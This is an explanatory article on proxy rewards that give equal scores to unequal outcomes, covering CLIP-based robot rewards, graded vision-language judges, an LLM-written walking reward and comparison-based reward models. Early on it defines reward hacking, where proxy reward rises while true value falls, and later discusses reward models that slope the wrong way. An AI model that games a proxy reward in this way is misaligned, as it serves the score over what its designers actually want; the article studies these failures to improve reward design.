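# Proxy rewards that give the same score to physically different outcomes

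## What is a flat region in a proxy reward?

A proxy reward is a score that a computer system maximises in place of what its designers want. Designers rely on proxies because what they want is usually hard to measure or write down. For example, there is no ready-made score for how helpful a language model's answers are or how properly a robot sets a table, so designers use a proxy to assign one. A flat region is a set of outcomes that differ in how good they are but get the same or nearly the same proxy score.

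The problem has grown in robotics. Engineers traditionally wrote a separate reward for every task, typically combining a distance to the target, which changes with every millimetre, with a condition for success, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that replace these hand-written rewards with reusable evaluators, which take in images and an instruction and return a judgement for any task. This saves a great deal of labour, but the judgement is not guaranteed to change with every millimetre.

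### Policies, optimisers and what they maximise

The true quantity is the measurable physical property that a task is about, such as a distance, a speed or an angle. The true value is how well an outcome meets the intended goal. Papers also call it the ground truth or gold reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, as is usual in robotics. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a language model itself, which turns a prompt into a probability distribution over answers. Both senses fit a broader definition of a policy as a probability distribution over what a system does. An optimiser is any procedure that changes the policy, or picks among its outputs, to raise the proxy reward.

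Policy gradient is a training method that shifts a policy's probabilities towards sampled outcomes that scored above average. Best-of-n selection trains nothing: it draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that keeps the policy's probabilities close to those of the starting policy. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

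expected proxy reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart and λ sets the price of drifting.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. Reward hacking occurs when proxy reward rises while true value falls. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the two usually rise together early in training. They can diverge wherever the proxy does not preserve the true order of outcomes.

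### A cup, a mark and three grades

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a mark. It places the cup d centimetres from the mark, where d is between 0 and 20, and the true value of the result is 1 − d/20. The judge is a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text as input). It gives the result one of three grades based on a photograph of the table, without a measurement of d.

| Distance d | True value | Judge's score | Largest difference in true value that vanishes |
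|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 cm | 1 down to 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| over 5 and up to 15 cm | 0.75 down to 0.25 | 0.5 | just under 0.5 |
| over 15 and up to 20 cm | 0.25 down to 0 | 0 | just under 0.25 |

The judge never scores a worse cup above a better one. But its scores change only at two boundaries, so some very unequal cups get the same score. Cups at 5.1 cm and 14.9 cm both get 0.5, although nearly half of the whole range of true value lies between them. Meanwhile, cups at 4.9 cm and 5.1 cm, which hardly anyone could tell apart by eye, get 1 and 0.5.

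If a cup is equally likely to land anywhere along the 20 cm, the chance that two cups get the same grade is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. So the judge identifies the better of two cups 62.5% of the time and returns a tie otherwise.

Real judges look much like this one. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward model grades the end of a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. Its rubric, reprinted in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), gives a 4 to any final state that is right in region and intent but misses one minor requirement. A cup 3 cm off its mark and a cup 6 cm off could both get a 4. A longer scale does not necessarily help. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues asked three language-model judges for scores from 0 to 100 and found that the scale carried about as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), twelve vision-language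 models estimated the slant of surfaces at 200 different angles, and their answers clustered at a few values.

### The definition, with a margin

Write v for the true value, r for the proxy reward and ε for a margin, a gap in score too small to count. Two outcomes a and b lie in a common flat region when

v(a) ≠ v(b) and |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε.

A set of more than two outcomes is flat when every pair in it has scores within ε of each other and at least some of the true values differ. Every pair has to be checked because two scores that are each within ε of a third may not be within ε of each other, whereas two scores that exactly equal a third always equal each other. With ε = 0.05, 0.50 is within ε of 0.54, and 0.54 is within ε of 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 are 0.08 apart and count as distinct.

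Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use the same kind of margin to define two measures of a reward. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal outcomes scores higher by more than ε:

D(ε) = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε | v(a) > v(b) ).

Specificity is the probability that two equally good outcomes score within ε of each other:

Spec(ε) = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε | v(a) = v(b) ).

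A flat region lowers discriminative ability. Low specificity is the opposite problem, in which a reward gives different scores to things that should score the same. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both won titles that year, and scored Jack Sock, who did not, at −18.8. The three-grade cup judge has perfect specificity, since it always gives two cups at the same distance the same grade, but its discriminative ability is 62.5% for any margin below 0.5.

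Whether a stretch of equal scores is a flat region depends on what people want from the task. The definition compares scores with the true value of an outcome, which may differ from a physical measurement such as distance. If the goal had been to get the cup anywhere within 5 cm of the mark, and closer brought no benefit, all outcomes with the top grade would be equally good, even though the cup's position could still vary by centimeters.

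Instrument makers have an older term, "dead band", for the range of physical values that give the same reading. JCGM's *4.17 dead band*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines it as the widest interval through which a quantity can change in both directions without a detectable change in the reading. For the cup judge that interval is 10 cm. A related entry, JCGM's *4.16 discrimination threshold*, defines the threshold as the largest change that goes undetected. This can depend on the value of the quantity, as it does here. A cup at 10 cm has to move 5 cm before its grade changes, while a cup at 14.9 cm loses its grade if it slips outward by little more than a millimetre.

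### Exact ties and very small differences

The margin means that "flat region" covers both exact ties and near-ties, and an optimiser responds to them differently. In a near-tie the scores still rank the outcomes, though by a tiny difference, while in an exact tie they don't rank them at all.

An exact tie at the top score leaves best-of-n selection with no basis for choosing between the tied answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gives an example with four candidate answers whose true values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector takes the 0.90, but if the judge gives all four the same top score, the selector has to choose at random and gets about 0.74 on average. When Landesberg had a language model score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, about 67% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties.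 Ties also affect policy gradient methods. GRPO, a widely used one, compares each sampled answer with others in the same group, so the update is zero when the whole group has identical rewards (*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

A smoother judge than the three-grade one can also have a flat region. Suppose the score falls from 1 to 0.51 over the first 5 cm, from 0.51 to 0.49 over the next 10 cm, and from 0.49 to 0 over the last 5 cm. This judge orders every pair of cups correctly, so best-of-n selection with it always finds the nearest cup. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly accurate reward is optimal for best-of-n. But the score changes by only 0.002 per centimetre in the middle of the table, against 0.098 per centimetre on either side. With a margin of 0.05, the middle is flat, and a policy whose cups land there has very little to learn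 from. Razin and colleagues also prove that policy gradient can become arbitrarily slow under a reward that ranks everything correctly, if the scores vary little across the policy's outputs.

The training method GRPO normally divides by the spread of scores within a group, which magnifies even very small differences but cannot separate outcomes with identical scores. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), magnifying small differences helps when the rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

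### Wrong slopes, noise and small scales

When a reward "does not work", the cause may be flatness or one of three other faults, and the remedies differ.

A reward has a wrong slope where the score rises as the outcome gets worse. The cup judge would have one if it gave 1 to cups between 5 and 15 cm and 0.5 to closer cups, perhaps because the arm hid the closer ones from the camera. A wrong slope trains the policy in the wrong direction, whereas a flat region gives it no guidance. The same reward model can be nearly flat in one setting and have a wrong slope in another. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to score a robot's attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They measured how often a successful attempt outscored one that opened the wrong drawer, where chance is 0.5. The figure was 0.539 for one starting policy, so Robometer barely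 separated the two outcomes. In a study with another starting policy and drawer layout, it was 0.372, so the wrong drawer usually scored higher.

A ranking statistic near one half, such as the 0.539, could mean that the reward is flat, giving the two kinds of attempt almost the same score. It could also mean that their scores vary widely and overlap. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the scores themselves.

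Noise is variation in the score when the outcome stays the same. Scores from language-model judges have both noise and ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports an experiment that drew ten ratings for each answer.

In that 2025 paper, one rating in five, and often more, differed from the most frequent rating for the same answer. In a separate comparison, better and worse answers often tied. Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise, but it doesn't help when a judge returns 0.5 every time a cup lands between 5 and 15 cm. Noise also makes a nearly flat region worse. With the smoother cup judge, a random error of 0.05 in each score would obscure the 0.02 difference between the best and worst cups in the middle band.

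A small scale is the mildest of these faults because it preserves every distinction between outcomes. If a judge divides a true value between 0 and 1 by 1,000, its scores all lie between 0 and 0.001, but multiplying them by 1,000 restores the original values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. For the same reason, ε is meaningful only relative to the range of the scores, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing how widely the scores spread.

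Multiplication cannot fix the smoother cup judge in the same way. It would enlarge the gaps in the middle of the table and at both ends by the same factor, so the middle would still be 49 times shallower. Scale does matter when the objective includes a KL penalty, because dividing every reward by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1,000. The policy then hardly moves from its starting point, which can look like flatness but can be corrected by lowering λ.

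### Why flatness depends on the policy

A reward only has to separate outcomes that the policy produces. If a clumsy robot's cups land anywhere within 20 cm, the three-grade judge gives all three grades. The scores have a variance of 0.125, higher than the true value's 0.083, so widely spread scores don't prove that a reward makes fine distinctions. If another robot's cups always land between 6 and 14 cm, the same judge scores every one 0.5. The variance is then zero, and the robot gets no signal that 6 cm is better than 14 cm. A robot whose cups land between 3 and 7 cm gets a strong signal from the same judge, because that range crosses a boundary between two grades.

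Razin and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. They define two rewards, each of which gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. Training with either reward is fast when the starting policy occasionally produces that reward's high-scoring answer, and can be arbitrarily slow when it almost never does. Likewise, in their experiments with publicly available reward models, the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another.

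Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified class of policies, training on a proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true value if the two differ only on outcomes that the starting policy rarely produces. A flat stretch between 15 and 20 cm therefore has almost no effect on training if the robot rarely misses by that much when training starts. However, the guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer those outcomes have to be at the start. Outcomes that are rare at first can become common during training. A robot that starts by putting cups all over the table and improves will eventually put nearly all of them within 5 cm of the mark, where every cup scores 1.

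## Where have flat regions been seen in rewards for physical tasks?

The cup judge is an invented example, but researchers have made similar plots of real rewards against a physical quantity or progress through a task. Few of the curves are simply flat. Rewards computed from camera images mostly rise towards the goal, with bumps and drops on the way. The two clearest plateaus come from a badly worded prompt and a formula that uses no images.

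### Similarity scores from CLIP

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) drew some of the early plots of this kind in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They computed the reward with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between the lists measures how well the image and sentence match. The reward was this cosine for an image of the current scene and a sentence describing the task.

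Rocamonde and colleagues began with two standard test problems. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They plotted the reward against the pole's angle and found that it peaked when the pole was upright and was well shaped around that point. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They plotted the reward against the car's horizontal position, and the maximum was in roughly the right place, at the top of the hill. They call the rest of the curve poorly shaped, which could mean that it has flat stretches, bumps or both.

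They suspected that the standard picture of MountainCar was too abstract for CLIP, so they added realistic textures to the mountain and the car. They also filtered out parts of the image that had little to do with the task. For this they used a second sentence, which describes the scene in its default state. If s, b and g are the lists of numbers for the image, the default sentence and the goal sentence, all scaled to length 1, the filtered reward is

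1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0 this is the plain cosine, and with α = 1 only the position along that line counts. Textures and filtering together gave a well-shaped curve that followed the outline of the hill. Training matched the plots. Agents succeeded every time on CartPole and on the textured MountainCar for most values of α, and training failed on the untextured version.

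The reward for a harder task probably had a flat region. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to take up eight poses, each described in one sentence. It learned five perfectly, including kneeling and the splits, but managed "hands on hips" in only 64% of attempts and "arms crossed" in none. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and they conjecture that CLIP cannot distinguish poses that differ so little. They did not plot the reward against arm position, which would have tested this.

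Model size mattered too. Of four CLIP models, only the largest gave a reward that trained the humanoid to kneel, and the other three had a success rate of zero. Yet the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size. The labels only marked each pose as kneeling or not kneeling, so a reward with one score for kneeling and another for everything else would match them perfectly. That reward would be flat over every pose on the way down, so agreement with the labels doesn't show whether a reward has the slope that training needs.

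Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of these limits. Later researchers kept the basic method and looked more closely at progress through a task. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, took six successful episodes from five simulated robot tasks and picked four frames from each, at 0, 33, 66 and 100% of completion. They scored each frame as

0.7 × similarity to the goal sentence − 0.3 × similarity to the first frame.

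The subtraction lowers the score of a scene that still looks as it did at the start. Four frames from each of the six episodes give three forward steps per episode, or 18 in all. A step passed if the score rose by more than 0.001. Thirteen steps passed, and all six episodes scored higher at the end than at the start.

Opening a cabinet drawer and walking a four-legged robot to a target both change the image a great deal, and Zhang and colleagues describe the score curves for these two tasks as reliably monotone. Scores covered a smaller range for inserting a peg into a hole and stacking cubes. The peg covers only about 7 pixels in the image that CLIP receives. Their CLIP model was also much smaller than the one used to teach kneeling, so a larger model might do better on these tasks.

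Their counts are less favourable than their description. The score rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. The drawer accounts for two episodes and the walking robot for a third, so at least one of these three had a step without a rise. The other four episodes each had at least one such step, so at least four of the five failed steps had no rise. Two different images almost never get exactly the same CLIP score, so most of the failures were probably drops, or small stretches where the score sloped the wrong way, rather than plateaus.

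Passing all 18 steps would not have ruled out a flat region either. The smoother cup judge from the previous section is flat in the middle of the table at a margin of 0.05, but it would still pass this test. Its score rises by about 0.013 between 33% and 66% of the way to the mark, well over the threshold of 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues accidentally produced one completely flat reward. In an alternative method, a vision-language model described each frame in words, and a second model compared the description with the goal. One prompt told the vision-language model to list only visibly completed actions, and to answer "No actions completed" if uncertain. The model gave that answer for every frame, even when the task was finished, and none of the 18 steps passed. With two other prompts, the same model passed 12 of the 18, so the wording of the prompt had caused the flat reward.

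In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted rewards along a whole ideal trajectory in which a robot arm presses a button from above. They compared plain CLIP with LIV and FuRL, two methods that adapt vision-language models to robot tasks. The scores swung up and down and often fell as the arm approached the button. LIV and FuRL gave negative scores throughout. This does not affect the ranking, since adding the same number to every score could make them all positive without changing the differences between them. But Zhou and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign that the models match instructions to images poorly.

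Repeated scoring cannot remove what Zhou and colleagues call noise in these curves, because CLIP always gives the same image the same score. The curve is jagged because the image changes in ways that have little to do with the button. When Zhou and colleagues mapped CLIP's representations of five tasks filmed from three viewpoints, the images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task.

Their own reward used a retrained version of CLIP, and it still fluctuated and gave some high scores too early. They therefore passed it through a threshold:

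σ(κ(r − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, θ is a cut-off taken from the scores in the first 10,000 steps, and κ sets how sharply the result rises around it. Scores well below θ all end up close to zero. This removes the false peaks by deliberately making the early part of the curve almost flat. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed during training.

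### Errors in graded outcomes

A judge that gives grades has to be checked differently, by comparing its grades with those that people consider correct. Lee and colleagues had 22 models, including two of their own, grade 2,831 episodes of real robots from 1 to 5, and compared the grades with labels that people had verified. Their RoboReward model with 8 billion parameters had the smallest average error, 0.665 grades. The average error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5, 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.607 for the lowest-ranked model, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL. The OpenAI and Google models date from 2025, so newer ones may well have smaller errors.

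The averages hide large differences in error between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one collection of household-like tasks and 1.366 on a collection of tabletop tasks with a different robot.

Average errors also don't show whether the mistakes were ties or reversals. Suppose the five grades are equally common, and one judge grades everything one level too low, except for 1s, which it grades correctly. Its average error is 0.8, but it separates nine of the ten possible pairs of unequal grades. Another judge gives a 2 to everything that deserves 1, 2 or 3, and a 4 to everything that deserves 4 or 5. Its average error is 0.6, lower than that of any model in the test, but it separates only six of the ten pairs. A judge that answered 3 every time would separate none, and its average error of 1.2 would still be lower than those of the two lowest-ranked models.

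Average error is still informative about training. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model and the performance of the policy it trained. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three different rewards and measured success over 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
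| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The person gave 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which is coarser than the five grades from either model. In this experiment, correct grades mattered more than having more levels.

Even a model with no errors on this benchmark would have flat regions, because many of the correct labels follow the rubric that gives a 4 for missing one minor requirement. The prompt used to produce those labels lists "small orientation or placement tolerances" among the requirements that can count as minor.

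### A walking reward written as code

A reward can also be flat when it has exact access to the physical quantity. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked GPT-5 to write a reward for a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk at 1 metre per second. GPT-5 received the simulator's source code without the benchmark's own reward. It returned this function:

reward = exp(−½((v − 1)/0.25)²) + 0.5 × (u + 1)/2 + 0.5 × exp(−½((h − 1.2)/0.2)²).

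Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, u is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, and h is the height of the torso in metres. The velocity term is a bell curve centred on 1 m/s, and its slope is

16(1 − v) × exp(−8(1 − v)²).

The benchmark's own reward multiplies a posture score by (5m + 1)/6, where m is the robot's speed in m/s up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. With perfect posture, the reward rises steadily by 0.83 as the robot speeds up from 0 to the target of 1 m/s, then stays level at higher speeds.

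| Speed (m/s) | GPT-5's velocity term | Slope of that term | Slope of the benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.607 | 2.43 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | changes from 0.83 to 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.607 | −2.43 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.135 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | −0.005 | 0 |

When the robot is standing still, the slope of GPT-5's velocity term is about 155 times smaller than the benchmark's. With a margin of 0.05, the term is flat from 0 to about 0.38 m/s, which are the speeds of a robot that is only starting to learn.

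The posture terms make this worse. GPT-5's reward gives a robot that stands still at the right height 1 point out of a possible 2, whereas the benchmark gives it only a sixth of the maximum. Speeding up from 0 to 0.25 m/s adds about 0.011 points, and letting the torso sink 4 centimetres below its ideal height subtracts the same amount, so a robot's first clumsy steps could easily lower its reward. Cao and colleagues point out that the only usable guidance at this stage comes from the posture terms, which favour standing still.

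The velocity term wrongly decreases above 1 m/s, since the task does not treat faster walking as a mistake. The benchmark's reward is constant at these speeds, but this is not a flat region because the task treats them all as equally good. The bell curve also gives the same velocity score to very different speeds. A robot at 0.5 m/s scores the same as one at 1.5 m/s, and a robot at 2 m/s scores the same as one that isn't moving.

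Cao and colleagues started with GPT-5's reward function and trained a second reward to correct it, using comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. On the walking tasks, the robots learned more slowly from this starting point than from a simple penalty for not being upright. But on robot-arm tasks, GPT-5's functions were the best of the three kinds of starting point. The slower learning can't be attributed to flatness alone, because the walking function also rewards standing still and penalises speed. The walking result also comes from only one function, which Cao and colleagues picked from five candidates because it ran best.

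### Higher scores for jerkier motion

Engineers usually want a robot to move smoothly, because jerky motion wears out its motors and uses more energy. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could reward smooth motion. Four models rated the look of about 100 clips of a simulated humanoid from 0 to 10, and the team compared the ratings with the acceleration of the robot's joints. All four models tended to give higher ratings to jerkier clips, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82 and a mean of 0.66.

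If the goal is smoothness, the reward slopes the wrong way, as in the *CriticHack* study, where the wrong drawer usually outscored the right one. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from videos of people, in which large movements look confident and small ones look stiff. But the models were rating appearance, and a jerky walk may really look better by that standard.

The clips came from two policies, one much jerkier on average than the other. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between the policies, which may also have differed in other visible ways.

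Another experiment in the same paper looks more like a flat region. Fu and colleagues trained policies to keep the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, without a limit on jerk. These policies' joint acceleration averaged between 1,038 and 1,340, about five to six times the 213 of a smoother policy. But their mean ratings were between 4.81 and 5.02, close to the smoother policy's 4.92. Ratings rose with jerk in another set of clips, but posture changed along with jerk in both sets, so neither comparison isolates the effect of jerk.

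The way the ratings were used in training also created a flat region. Fu and colleagues requested one rating every 200,000 steps, smoothed it with earlier ratings, and added the same bonus to every step until the next rating arrived, so a smooth step and a jerky step earned the same bonus. The bonus could change how much the robot gained by staying upright, but it could not favour a particular way of walking. Joint acceleration rose by 136% when Fu and colleagues used the ratings without their separate corrections for smoothness. Because the bonus was constant between ratings, this rise is weak evidence that the robot moved jerkily because the models rated jerky motion higher.

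### Sampling, cameras and repeated scores

A plateau is visible in a curve only if the curve has enough points. A plateau between 35% and 65% of the way through a task would fall between two of Zhang and colleagues' frames. The slant estimates in *Anchored, Not Graded* covered 200 angles, so the clustering of the answers was visible.

Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. scored successful attempts, but a robot that is still learning mostly fails. Its arm comes down beside the button, or its peg slides past the hole. A reward could rise steadily along the ideal path and still be flat across all these failures.

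A reward curve from one camera angle may not hold for another. With realistic textures, Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel in 91% of attempts with the original camera and in 100% after they moved the camera. Zhou and colleagues found grouping by viewpoint, which suggests that a new camera angle could change CLIP's scores more than a change in the task does.

Repeated scoring matters for models that write out their ratings, because a difference or a tie between two clips that were each rated once could be due to chance. Two clips that both get a 5 the first time might average 4.6 and 5.3 over ten ratings, which would mean the judge can distinguish them. Fu and colleagues collected only one rating per clip from each of four models. The models' overall ratings of individual clips had an agreement of −0.008, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This does not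 show that the ratings were random, because the statistic also penalises models for using different parts of the rating scale.

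## Why do learned and language-based rewards lose fine distinctions?

A distinction can be lost at several points between a scene and its score. The judge may have only a few grades to choose from. A model may represent an angle internally but still output a round number. Training may have required only a match or a ranking, the input may lack the relevant information, or an engineer may have written a tolerance into the code. The cause matters because a more capable model would help with only some of these problems.

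### Grades and round numbers

If a judge with k grades gives an outcome grade i with probability pᵢ, two independent outcomes get the same grade with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ², which is never less than 1/k. A five-grade judge therefore gives the same grade to at least 20% of pairs, however accurate it is, and to more if it uses some grades more often than others.

Rewards based on comparisons can be just as coarse. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a robot reward in which a vision-language model writes a short comparison of the scene at different moments, and a program converts the text into +1, −1 or 0. A gripper that has moved a centimetre closer to a cup and one that has completed the task can both earn +1.

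Adding grades breaks some ties, but not always correctly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports how often judges gave the higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred, and how often they did so or tied. The rates of ties and wrong orders follow by subtraction:

| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
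| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

When the ten-grade scale broke a tie, Llama usually ranked the pair correctly. InternLM was right only about half the time, roughly what random guessing would give, so the longer scale mostly replaced its ties with noise.

Judges also leave much of the scale unused. In the same study, two of the larger judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected. The suggested reason is that most answers look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

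A language model's scores also depend on the numbers at the ends of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges, then converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100. On the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0 to 5 range. Between 14% and 16% of scores differed that much on the ranges 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 6 to 7, but 81.5% did on the range 6.2 to 7.2, which is equally wide.

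A habit of answering in round numbers would explain this. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, a judge that gives excellent work a 7 is giving it the equivalent of only 80 out of 100. The scale from 1.3 to 2.04 also has an odd upper limit but caused little trouble, perhaps because the round number 2 is close to the top. The same habit could also explain why Gondara and colleagues found so few effective levels on a scale from 0 to 100.

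*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that language models agreed most closely with people when scoring from 0 to 5. But a coarse scale can raise agreement by rounding away small disagreements, and it also rounds away small differences in quality, so the scale with the best agreement may not be the best at separating outcomes.

### From an internal representation to a written number

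In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a June 2026 study, models could answer with any angle from −90° to 90°, so the scale can't explain the results. Each image showed two flat, polka-dotted surfaces that met in a ridge or a valley. There was no shading or outline, so the only clue to the slant was how the dots changed in size and shape. The study combined ten slants from 25° to 60°, ten fields of view from 5° to 60° and the two fold directions into 200 conditions. Each condition had twelve random dot patterns, which made 2,400 images, 400 of them for testing.

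People who do this task underestimate the slant by nearly half, but their estimates still rise with it. Models from six open-source families instead mostly answered with a few values, such as 0°, 45° and −45°. In many cases one value made up more than half of a model's answers, and median errors were above 40°. Hints about the dots, technical wording, a structured answer format and four solved examples made no consistent difference, and one model copied the −23° from an example in its prompt. Averaging ten answers to the same question did not help either, because they hardly varied.

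The models nevertheless contained information about slant. A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. The researchers used 2,000 labelled images to fit probes to the image information that enters the language part of three models. On the 400 test images, the probes explained between 83% and 89% of the variation in slant, with average errors of 10° to 15°. They also produced between 333 and 354 different values.

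This comparison favours the probes, which had 2,000 labelled examples while the models had at most four. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes it fairer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, on the same images:

| Passes through the training images | Average error | Different answers to 400 images | Times the most common answer appeared |
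|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 3 | 208 |
| 3 | 18.9° | 38 | 114 |
| 10 | 5.6° | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 4.7° | 171 | 10 |

The images had 200 different true slants. After 100 training passes, the model gave nearly 200 different answers, though they still clustered at certain values. Its error was well below the 14.5° error of the probe on the same model. The language part can therefore express slant in fine steps, but it did so only after training on this task.

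*Anchored, Not Graded* suggests an explanation, which it labels speculative. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token, so when the correct answer is 45, the loss does not directly favor 44 over a number much further away. Round numbers are also common in ordinary text. But fine-tuning with the same kind of loss produced finely graded answers, so the loss cannot be the whole explanation.

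Counting experiments point to the same step. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text and up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. When shown 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number, although it could count that many characters in text. Many of its wrong answers were 49, 5 or 6, so boards with quite different numbers of stones got the same answer.

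The model could still compare quantities that it could not name. When Pang and colleagues asked it whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items, it was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence than their probe, which recovered the count almost perfectly, because the probe only detected whether each position held a stone, and Pang and colleagues added up the detections themselves. The probe result shows that the model registered every stone, but not that it computed the total.

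They also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, on smaller boards with up to 20 stones. Its accuracy fell sharply above five stones, although a probe of its internal representations was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. But its errors were spread across many numbers rather than concentrated on a few, so the step from representation to words produced something closer to noise than to a flat region, where different counts get the same answer.

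### Training that asks only for a match or an order

CLIP is trained to score an image's own caption above the captions of other images in the same batch. A picture of a kneeling figure has to score higher with "kneeling" than with "a bowl of fruit", but the training sets no target score for a half-kneeling figure.

Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, tested how well a similar model, SigLIP2, orders intermediate states. They took pairs of moments from simulated attempts to press a button, open a drawer or open a door, and checked whether SigLIP2 scored the moment with the higher true reward as the better match to the instruction. It did in 46.85% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On the button task, its scores tended to fall, rather than stay flat, as an expert robot made progress.

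Roy and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on successful attempts at other tasks with six different objectives. The simplest, a triplet loss, did best and raised the figure to 68.88%. For an earlier and a later image from the same attempt, the loss is

max(0, S(goal, earlier) − S(goal, later) + α),

where S is the similarity to the instruction and α is a fixed margin. The loss is exactly zero once the later image scores higher by α. This is true whether the two images are a moment apart or at opposite ends of the task, so the loss teaches an order and does not require larger steps in the score for larger steps in progress.

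Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a beats b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The S-shaped function σ is called a sigmoid. When a wins the comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), which falls as the gap between the scores grows. It falls more and more slowly:

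| Gap in score | Probability that a wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Fall in the loss per unit of extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At a score gap of 6, the sigmoid has saturated, so widening the gap further hardly changes its output. Suppose raters always prefer a cup 1 cm from its mark to one at 2 cm, and the one at 2 cm to one at 20 cm. Scores of 12, 6 and 0 are evenly spaced, even though the second step in distance is eighteen times as long as the first. Training does little to correct this spacing because the scores already fit the preferences almost perfectly.

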